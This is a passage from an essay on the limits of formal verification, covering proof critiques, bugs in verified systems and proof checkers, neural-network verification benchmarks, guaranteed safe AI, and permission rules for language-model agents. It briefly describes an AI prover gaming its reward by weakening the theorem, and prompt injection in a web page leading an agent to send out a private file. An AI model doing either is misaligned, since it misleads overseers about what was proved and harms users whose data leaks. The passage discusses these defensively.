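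Hall, Bowen and Hinchey also had a stake in the answer. Hall worked for a company that sold software developed with formal methods and, according to Bowen and Hinchey, ran courses in Z. Bowen chaired the Z User Group, and Hinchey was its treasurer. ICL, a computer company, funded Hinchey, and he and Bowen mention its theorem prover in their reply about tools. The three men's experience is still relevant because few other people had used formal methods on commercial projects, but readers needed someone else to check their claims.

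Bowen and Hinchey stated as fact that Z had cut the development costs of CICS by 9%. Finney and Fenton (1996), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of Z*, independently examined the public documents and concluded that the project was valuable but that nobody had substantiated its figures.

Several of Hall's replies also succeed by changing the subject. Critics said formal methods were difficult and expensive, and Hall answered that formal specification was easy and cheap, but agreed that proof was neither. A critic who had proof in mind was largely right about the state of the field in 1990. *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods*, a consultant's newsletter, is more generous to the critics and concedes that "a lot of these myths are actually mostly accurate", though incomplete.

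Bowen and Hinchey (1994) admitted in the summary of *Seven more myths of formal methods*, an earlier version of their article, that the vast majority of potential users never became actual users. Amey doubts that this counts against formal methods, because the software industry often adopts or rejects techniques without analysing their merits, and the experts managers consult may not recommend a method that would threaten their own status. These explanations may well be right, but they would account for the rejection of a bad method just as easily as the rejection of a good one.

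## The objection that a proof covers a model, not the machine

Hall answered the myth that formal methods guarantee perfect software by conceding that proofs can contain mistakes and that the real world is not a formal system. Critics had already used each point to argue that program verification was misconceived. If they are right, premise 3 is worth very little, because a proof that covers every case of a model would give an engineer no reliable knowledge of the machine.

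### Proofs that nobody reads

The older argument is about trust, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) began it in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A published proof isn't enough, because it can be wrong. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. According to De Millo and colleagues, other mathematicians catch such errors by retelling a proof in their own words, generalising it and using it in other fields, and a theorem deserves belief once it has survived this process.

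Proofs about programs get no such treatment, because they are long, shallow and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof and wrote, "Nobody is ever going to read it." A programmer could only take such a proof on faith.

They also denied that proofs of small algorithms would add up to proofs of large systems. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable. Real programs also keep changing, and they saw no reason to expect a proof to remain valid after even a one-line change. They predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program.

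De Millo and colleagues also feared that designers who trusted verification would leave out other safeguards. They cited Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected programmers to verify every program. They compared this attitude to the one that sank the Titanic.

The prediction turned out to be wrong. The developers of seL4 verified a working operating-system core, and the developers of CompCert verified most of a compiler for the language C. Nobody has to read these proofs line by line, because a program called a proof checker examines every step. People do have to trust the checker, but many people use the same one for unrelated proofs, and De Millo and colleagues argue that much the same kind of repeated use makes a theorem believable.

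Leslie Lamport replied to them in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a later comment on the letter, he credited them with excellent observations but said they drew wrong conclusions and offered readers a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a wildly unrealistic version of verification.

Some of their observations have lasted well, including the point that engineers build reliable bridges without proving them perfect. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, later asked how software had become so reliable without proof. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, report that Hoare and Donald MacKenzie both credited better programming languages, defensive programming, inspection and testing. MacKenzie wondered how long these would be enough as software grew more complex, and Gleirscher and colleagues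 think they may not be enough for robots.

De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that requirements are informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other, and no proof checker can verify that step.

### Fetzer's objection and the wet floor

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In *Program Verification* (1988), Fetzer distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract structure, so logical deduction can establish facts about it. A program running on a computer has physical effects, which people can learn about only through observation, and observation never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" was "not even a theoretical possibility".

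The article caused an uproar, which the logician Jon Barwise (1989) reviewed in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Fetzer's critics Bevier, Smith and Young admitted that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function that describes it. But they thought the difference was too small to matter, and that anyone who denied all connection between the two would have to reject physics too.

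Barwise agreed with Fetzer that the gap exists but disagreed about what follows from it, because all applied mathematics has the same gap. An engineer who calculates the load on an ideal beam learns something about the actual beam only to the extent that the two are alike. The conclusion is true of the world if the model fits, but usually nobody can prove that it fits, so the evidence has to come from experience. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and know how they work.

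Barwise was less confident about a computer's surroundings. A program can compute exactly what its designers intended and still fail because they did not anticipate a situation or a type of user. Barwise thought surroundings and users were far harder to model than a computer, or even the solar system. This makes autonomous systems a hard case, because the corridor rover's surroundings include floors, doors and people, whereas a compiler's are mostly text files.

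A wet floor can be enough to cause a collision. The engineer calculated that the rover needs a gap of 1.31 m at 2 m/s, assuming that its brakes deliver at least 2 m/s². If they deliver only 1.5 m/s² on a wet floor, the rover still covers 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s before the brakes come on. Stopping from that speed now takes 2.1²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.47 m, so the rover needs about 1.68 m in all. It would hit an obstacle 1.31 m away at about 1.05 m/s, half the speed at which it began to brake.

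The proof is still valid. It shows that *if* the brakes deliver at least b, the rover does not hit the obstacle, but on the wet floor they deliver less than the assumed b = 2. Fetzer is right that no deduction could have told the engineer how slippery the floor would be. Barwise is also right, because the same theorem gives the correct gap of 1.68 m once somebody supplies the correct braking figure. Anyone who reads the theorem can see that it depends on this figure. Three hundred test stops on a dry floor depend on the same assumption, but a tester could easily miss it.

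So the objection refutes the belief that a proof makes a machine perfect. It would refute the modest thesis only if the assumptions behind useful proofs were usually too many to list or too hard to check.

### Where verified systems have failed

The "trusted base" is everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the real system. It consists mainly of the specification, the assumptions about the world, the unverified code, and the tools and hardware. The best evidence on how these parts fail comes from ordinary computing. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers and that had machine-checked proofs.

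Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and eleven were in what they call the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer.

A specification can omit a requirement that users take for granted. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and users of a system like IronFleet expect it to carry out the request only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off duplicate removal, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. A proof checker cannot settle a disagreement about what the specification should require.

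Chapar and Verdi both relied on assumptions that common faults in distributed systems can violate. Chapar's servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, but the algorithm assumed a reliable network. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's recovery code assumed that every entry in its log on disk was complete. If a server crashed halfway through writing an entry, it crashed again whenever it tried to restart.

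Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks, but its unverified connecting code did not check for these characters in the text a client sent. A client could hide a second command inside the first, and the server then gave wrong answers to later requests.

**Faulty tools.** Under some conditions, such as when incompatible libraries were installed, IronFleet's verification framework could approve incorrect programs.

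If a proof concerns source code, the compiler is also part of the trusted base. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct output, so if it gives different outputs when built with different compilers, at least one compiler has a bug. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Engineers routinely used several of these compilers for safety-critical devices. One version of GCC, a very common compiler, treated 1 as greater than 255 in a simple comparison. A similar error in the rover's distance check could make the rover drive into a wall, despite a proof that the source code is correct.

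Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The supposed disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid. The Lean team fixed the bug an hour after receiving the report, according to its *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any statement accepted. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

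People can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. The security company Trail of Bits constructed a bogus Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a feature that requires users to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean lists this extra assumption for anyone who asks.

An honest engineer is unlikely to trigger a bug in a proof checker's kernel by accident, so for most robots a wrong specification or a false assumption is a much bigger worry. Faulty hardware could invalidate the guarantees of any of these proofs, but Fonseca and colleagues left it out of their study, along with operating systems and the core of each verifier.

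### Where the bugs were missing

The same studies also give good evidence for proof. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other. They found none in the verified systems, although protocols are notoriously hard to implement and mature unverified systems have had many protocol bugs. They also found no bugs in the shim layer of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

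A verified design is not enough to get this result. Verdi implements a protocol called Raft, which many companies have implemented without verifying their code. Raft has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs based on it. The article also points out that the specification covers only the core of the protocol. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding such bugs. It still considers a formal specification a great starting point and expects implementations would have far more bugs without one.

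CompCert provides a similar comparison. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in it, but they were in parts that nobody had proved correct. In every other compiler they tested, Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle end, which rewrites programs to make them run faster, but they found none in CompCert's middle end. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the passage in which they call this "the striking thing" about their CompCert results.

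We shouldn't make too much of the comparison for distributed systems. Fonseca and colleagues studied only three systems, all research prototypes, and they warn against generalising from 16 bugs. Mature systems also have many more users to report bugs. But it would be quite a coincidence if the bugs in both studies fell outside the proved parts for reasons unrelated to proof.

This pattern makes the remaining bugs easier to find. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs at interfaces that typically consist of a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of the trusted base. The tests they built for those interfaces detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

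Robots have much larger interfaces with the world than compilers and servers do. Verdi's developers could have read in the operating system's documentation that a crash can leave a log entry incomplete, but no such documentation exists for a wet corridor. The evidence from compilers and servers therefore supports using proof on a robot's decision-making software, but it is weak evidence that the whole robot will be safe.

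### Cheap proofs and the specification bottleneck

Until recently, the proof was usually the part of verification that took the most work. AI systems can now write many proofs with little human effort. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the difficulty has moved to the specification and the model. They open with the head of Anthropic's Claude Code product, who had an AI describe a piece of software formally and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real. But finding bugs does not show that the rest of the code is correct, and if the same AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, somebody still has to check the model and the specification.

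One of their examples comes from a benchmark for AI systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. Researchers gave a system a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system translated the step but restricted x to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable. The robot with the jammed PARK signal met its specification in the same vacuous way.

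The formal model can also be wrong. In another benchmark, researchers asked Claude to specify the version of Raft used in a program called Etcd. Claude produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, the specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

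Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress the parts that need experts. However, the figures they cite come from other researchers. Their point about incentives is also plausible, because an AI system rewarded whenever a proof succeeds can get the reward by weakening the theorem. If it is asked to prove that the rover never hits anything, it might add the assumption that every obstacle is at least 2 m away.

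Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains why this mattered less before. When a proof took specialists years, others could reasonably assume that the theorem wasn't trivial. Reviewers also examined projects like seL4 and CompCert, and other researchers built on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than anyone can review in this way. Keles would like people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the verified properties and everything the proof assumes.

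This partly vindicates De Millo and colleagues. Machines can replace the social process in checking the steps of a proof, but not in deciding whether the theorem is the one people need. A specification is usually much shorter than a proof, though, so people can read it.

### Remedies and their limits

Engineers can test a specification before they rely on it, and *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) shows why they should. In B, a formal method used in industry, Jaeger and Hardin specified a number that equals both 0 and 1. Most B tools would report this specification as "100% proven", because anything follows from a contradiction. They also mention a published specification of a database of people in which every new person must have a father and a mother. The database starts empty, so nobody can ever add the first person.

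One remedy is to require the engineer to back any specification of the form "if P, then Q" with an example showing that P can happen. This check would immediately expose the false claim about 3ˣ. Animating the specification, as Hall suggested, would help catch mistakes like the one in the database.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the specification by breaking the program on purpose. Their tool disables parts of the program and repeats the verification. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not cover what the disabled parts did.

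Tolmach and Klaus suggest comparing a model with the code by running both on the same generated inputs and looking for differences. This catches some mistakes but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. They prefer a mechanical translator with fixed rules, since correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it.

None of these tests will reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. If nobody tells the rover's designers that the corridor has a glass door, the specification, the model and the program may all leave out the door and still match one another. Having more people read the specification may help, but the capture-the-flag experiment is a reason not to rely on their review.

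Engineers can also monitor assumptions while the machine runs. The rover could measure its deceleration whenever it brakes. If it measured 1.5 m/s², its software could put that figure into the formula and lower the speed limit. With 1.31 m of clear space, the new limit would be 1.74 m/s.

But the rover has to brake on the wet floor to detect that it is wet, and the first puddle may be right in front of an obstacle. A brake test at the start of each trip would help if the whole floor were wet, but not if there were only one puddle. It would be safer to assume 1.5 m/s² from the start, though the rover would then have to keep an extra 0.37 m of clearance on dry days. Other assumptions are harder to monitor. For example, if the sensor misses an obstacle, a monitor that uses the same sensor will miss it too.

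End-to-end proof is meant to shrink the trusted base. A verified compiler like CompCert makes compilation much less likely to introduce an error. A proof about the compiled machine code goes further by removing the need to trust the compiler at all. Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, since people still have to trust a mathematical description of the processor and of how the operating system runs programs.

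Researchers are applying the same idea to proof checkers. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker for Lean, written in Lean, as a step towards verifying the checker itself. This checker may already be useful for checking proofs a second time. When Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, they noted that nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof, but they believed Lean4Lean did not have the bug.

Even a proof that extends down to the hardware is about a model of the hardware, as Daylight points out in a blog post on end-to-end verification. For the rover, engineers could in principle connect the theorem about stopping distances to the source code, the machine code and the processor design, but they would still have to measure how well the brakes work on a wet floor.

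## The objection that learned behaviour cannot be specified

Critics say that for many learned components, engineers cannot write down what a proof should show. An engineer worried about a wet floor can state the assumption that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², but nobody can define "pedestrian" as a condition on the brightness of camera pixels. The definition would have to include people in wheelchairs and people half hidden by parked vans, but exclude people on posters. An engineer who could write it would have little need for a neural network to detect pedestrians.

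Critics also object that neural networks are too large to analyse exhaustively. This objection is weaker than it was ten years ago, but the one about definitions is nearly as strong as it was then.

### What local robustness means

Researchers who verify image classifiers usually take one correctly classified picture at a time and try to prove that no tiny change to it would alter the network's answer. A closely related question, which Luckcuck describes as a key correctness property, is whether the network could classify two inputs differently when they look identical to a person.

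A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance d, if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ d for all i, class(x′) = class(x)

In words, changing every input value by up to d never changes the class. For pictures, d is often 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

A small example shows how a tool proves this. A neural network consists of units, each of which adds up its inputs after multiplying them by fixed weights. The most common kind of unit, called a ReLU, passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose the corridor rover has a network of two such units that compares the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, a and b:

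h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), y = h₁ + h₂

It reports "obstacle" if y is above 0.3, because a sharp contrast may be the edge of something. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, y is 0.5, so the network reports an obstacle. To find out whether that answer survives changes of up to 0.05, a verifier can use bound propagation, which pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

- a lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and b between 0.25 and 0.35.
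- a − b lies between 0.40 and 0.60, and so does h₁.
- b − a is always negative, so h₂ is 0.
- y lies between 0.40 and 0.60, which is always above 0.3.

This proves that the answer is stable for infinitely many pictures. If each pixel can change by 0.15, the range for y widens to between 0.20 and 0.80 and the proof fails. It should fail, because a = 0.65 and b = 0.45 give a y of 0.20, and the network's output is "clear".

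Sometimes the proof fails even though the property is true. For example, if a = b = 0.5 and each input can change by up to 0.08, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.16, so adding the ranges gives an upper bound of 0.32 for y, which is above the limit. But y never exceeds 0.16, because the two units are never positive at the same time. The verifier can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases, a ≥ b and a ≤ b, but a network with n units may need 2ⁿ cases.

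The verifier can also describe the ranges more carefully, for example with the zonotopes in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which record how values depend on the same inputs. Here each unit's output lies between half its total and half its total plus 0.08. The two totals are opposites, so the halves cancel when the outputs are added, and the verifier can show that y lies between 0 and 0.16 without any splitting.

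Ranges computed in this way may be too wide but never too narrow. If everything in the range satisfies the property, the network does too, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the verifiers that scale to large networks therefore usually cannot prove every true property.

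### A stable answer can be wrong

Suppose a person in a grey coat stands in front of a grey wall, so that a and b are both 0.5. The network outputs "clear", and we have just proved that it will still do so under any change to the pixels of up to 0.08. The rover drives into the person even though the proof is valid.

Local robustness compares the network's output on one picture with its output on another. Judging whether either output is correct still requires a person to have labelled the first picture. The guarantee also covers only pictures very close to labelled ones, and almost no picture a car's camera captures on the road will be within 1/255 of one in the test set. Robustness cannot be required at every possible input, because a classifier that can output both "obstacle" and "clear" has to switch between them somewhere, and a small change near that boundary will alter the output.

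Some researchers get around the missing definition by using another network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a generator draws a camera picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property can then be about distance instead of pixels, requiring the estimate to be close to the distance requested. The winning tool proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. However, the generator is then part of the specification, and the proof does not cover a lorry lying on its side if the generator never draws one.

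### The collision-avoidance networks

The trouble with definitions mostly disappears when a network's inputs have a plain physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Researchers replaced the original design's lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The condition "the intruder is directly ahead and approaching" can therefore be written as a set of inequalities on those numbers.

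In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of these networks. Each has 300 ReLU units, so trying every combination of active and inactive units would mean checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. During the search, it temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from max(0, total), then tries to correct it. It splits the problem into two cases only if these corrections keep failing. Often it had to split on only about a tenth of the units.

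For two properties about an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex proved on all 42 networks tested that the system never reports "clear of conflict". A property about distant, slow intruders was harder to prove, taking about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on four more. Another property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the specification needed correcting. They also warn that Reluplex rounds its numbers, so its results are not strictly guaranteed.

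The ACAS Xu benchmark is now easy. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them.

But these properties concern a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft responds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, they found near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. Finding one usually took less than a minute of computing. In one case, an intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned the aircraft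 back into it.

Their method rounds the inputs to a finite grid, works backwards from every possible collision and runs the network at each grid point, so the size of the network doesn't matter. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. For comparison, they ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. A batch found an average of 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the altitude gap was closing. The backward search found collisions of both kinds.

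Rounding the inputs doesn't make it practical to test a neural network on every possible camera image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and even if each were rounded to "dark" or "bright", there would be 2³⁰⁷² images to test.

### What the verifiers can do in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

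A selection of its results shows how much the answer depends on the task:

| Task | Network parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
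| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall 94% is partly due to the mix of questions. Nearly a third are about sentence classification, which is easy for the best tools. Without those questions, the winner's share falls to 91%. The people who propose the benchmarks also choose questions they hope a tool might settle within minutes.

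Still, a network's size is no longer a good general objection to analysing it. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, and the winner proved every property, although some of the properties allowed changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but use more complicated arithmetic, and 77 of their 200 questions remained open. Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty.

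The tools often prove only very modest claims. In the benchmark with the moving camera, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Even a tiny bump would move a robot's camera more than that. Where the changes were larger, the results could be poor. The traffic-sign networks had classified between 82% and 96% of German test pictures correctly, yet the winning tool proved robustness in none of the 45 cases and found counterexamples in 36.

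Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network classified 84% of test pictures correctly, and for 66%, a verifier could also prove the answer robust to changes of 2/255. A network trained for changes of 8/255 classified 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%.

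Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the winner received one penalty. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while the winner reported that 123 did. The designers had removed the pictures with known counterexamples, so this benchmark could hardly expose a false claim of proof. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere, so 123 seems the safer figure. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 questions without a penalty.

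### Verifying what surrounds the network

Advocates have a good reply to the problem of definitions, which is to leave the network unverified and prove properties of the software around it, such as a governor or a shield.

The reply fails if that software relies on the same faulty perception. If the camera network misses the person in the grey coat, a monitor that reads the network's output does nothing, even if engineers have proved the monitor correct.

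A monitor with its own sensor is much better. A laser scanner can measure that something is 1.31 m away without identifying it, so the rule "never hit anything" doesn't need a definition of a person. This is why the proofs for ground robots are useful even though no one has specified vision.

But two sensors may fail together, just as separately written versions of a program do. If the camera and the scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle about one time in a million. If thick fog blinds both in one encounter out of 10,000, the combined rate is at least a hundred times higher. Engineers have to measure how often the sensors fail together, because they can't establish it by proof.

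A car also cannot treat every object as a generic obstacle, because some decisions require a person or a system to recognise what the object is. The car has to wait for a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb but drive past a lamp post in the same place. It also has to obey a police officer's hand signals, which Waymo's cars sometimes failed to do.

Extra safety layers can also interfere with one another. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car with a path planner, a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a sharp turn facing a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray. The safety system then slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit further. The car could get stuck, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. None of these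 components was learned, and each was simple on its own. This supports verifying the surrounding software as a whole, which formal methods can do, but it also shows that adding a monitor does not always improve a system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, made a much more ambitious proposal, to extend proof to powerful AI systems in general. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty.

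The analysis of ACAS Xu by Bak and Tran is a small example of the same structure. Their world model was a set of equations for two aircraft, their specification was a distance of 500 feet, and their verifier was the backward search. The approach worked, refuting the general claim and proving a narrower one. But their world model didn't allow the intruder to turn, which a real one may do.

Andrew Dickson and other critics think this difficulty makes the larger ambition unachievable, because nobody can model the physical world well enough. An AI system that designs drugs acts on human bodies, and no set of equations reliably predicts what a new molecule will do in the body. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can take.

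One reply is that a safety proof needs only a model broad enough to include whatever happens, not a prediction of what will happen. The proofs for ground robots assume a maximum speed for people rather than a theory of how they behave, which covers a child chasing a ball as well as an adult standing still. Using the example of self-driving cars, David Manheim similarly argued in 2024 that a proof can be valuable as long as its assumptions are explicit.

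This is a good reply for cars and robots, where engineers can find such limits. It is hard to say what the equivalent of a top speed would be for a system that gives medical advice or writes persuasive text. A model broad enough to include every possible reaction would probably also include disasters, so the verifier would have to reject everything the system might do.

Another reply is that AI systems could build the world models. Neural networks already serve as small world models. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network represents the motion of a drone, and the tools have to show that a learned controller keeps the drone stable. The winner settled all 80 questions, 68 of them with a proof. Those proofs apply only to a drone that behaves as the network predicts. Engineers can check that network against known equations of flight, but they would have nothing comparable for checking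 a model of a society or an economy.

The critics therefore seem right about general-purpose AI, at least for now. They are less persuasive about narrow systems, where a rough but cautious model may be enough.

### Permission rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides which software tools to use, for example to read files, send email or make payments. Nobody can test such a model on every possible text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts ten fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that verification is practical only if the set of inputs has a structure that a tool can exploit, rather than including every text up to some length.

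A small filter in front of the model is easier to verify, but the problem of definitions remains. One of the competition's sentence classifiers is for recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. An unverified language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier then checks the classifier over a region around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The winning verifier refuted 61% of the properties checked across the two classifiers. Even a successful proof covers only a region of numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside it.

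Tool calls are a better place for formal rules, because they have a fixed format. A checker between the model and its tools can block any call that breaks a rule. For example:

□(read(private file) ⟹ □¬send(outside address))

In words, once the agent has read a private file, it never sends anything to an outside address. If every call must pass through the checker, and the checker is correct, this holds whatever the model writes, even if hidden instructions in a web page trick it into trying to send the file. The proof doesn't depend on the model's judgement, just as the proofs for ground robots don't depend on which safe path the robot takes.

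Amazon's policy language Cedar allows an individual request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. Analysis tools can compare two sets of rules to find requests that one allows and the other blocks, which can reveal a mistake before an agent runs.

A rule about single requests can miss harm that builds up over many requests. If an agent may refund up to $100 at a time, twenty refunds of $90 all comply with the rule but add up to $1,800. The engineer needs a rule about the total and a checker that keeps a record of earlier refunds. Similarly, a ban on sending email does little if the agent can also run arbitrary programs that connect to the internet.

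Strict rules also get in the way of useful work. After reading one private file, the agent above couldn't email a restaurant to book a table. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is more selective. It tracks the source of each piece of data and checks whether that data may go to a particular tool. It completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, moderately fewer than the 84% completed by an unprotected system.

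The rules work best when they refer to things that the checker can observe exactly, such as an address, an amount or the origin of a file. A rule like "never send confidential information" requires a judgment about what is confidential. If a second language model makes that judgment, the checker again depends on a learned component, and a harmless-looking paraphrase may get through. Permission rules also don't ensure that the agent does what the user asked. If a user asks for a Friday flight, the agent can buy a Thursday one and still satisfy every rule, as long as the flight is within budget and from an approved airline.

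## What industrial projects achieved

Most of the checks described so far ran on prototypes, benchmarks or simulations. Companies have also used formal methods on trains, microchips and cloud services that millions of people then relied on, and on a helicopter that professional attackers tried to take over.

### Driverless trains in Paris

In 1988 the Paris transport operator RATP and two manufacturers began work on SACEM, a computerised signalling system for the commuter trains of RER Line A. They wanted the line to carry 25% more traffic without becoming less safe. According to Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, in *Formal Methods*, the software had 21,000 lines, and the team formally specified and verified the 63% they regarded as safety-critical. They wrote the specification in B, which the signalling engineers didn't know, so the verifiers translated it into French by hand. The engineers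 had to judge the specification from this translation, which no tool had checked.

SACEM went into service in 1989. By 2009 the trains it controlled had carried passengers on about seven billion journeys. The developers said that formal verification had made the system safer. But SACEM also detects errors while it runs and tolerates some equipment faults, so its record doesn't show how much the proofs contributed.

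Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998, went further. Its trains have no drivers, and its safety-critical software controls when they run and stop and when the train and platform doors open. Such software would typically be required to keep the doors closed while the train is moving. In B, engineers start from an abstract description and add detail in stages until it is close to a program. At each stage, a tool lists the statements that somebody must prove to show that the new version still does what the previous one required. The shuttle at Roissy airport followed in 2007.

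| | Métro Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers a day | 350,000 | 40,000 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of program code (Ada) | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proofs that needed human guidance | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Time spent on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

People had to guide about 2,250 proofs for Line 14 and about 1,440 for the shuttle, and they completed roughly 315 a month in both projects. The shuttle project was much larger but took less human effort because the tools proved more on their own.

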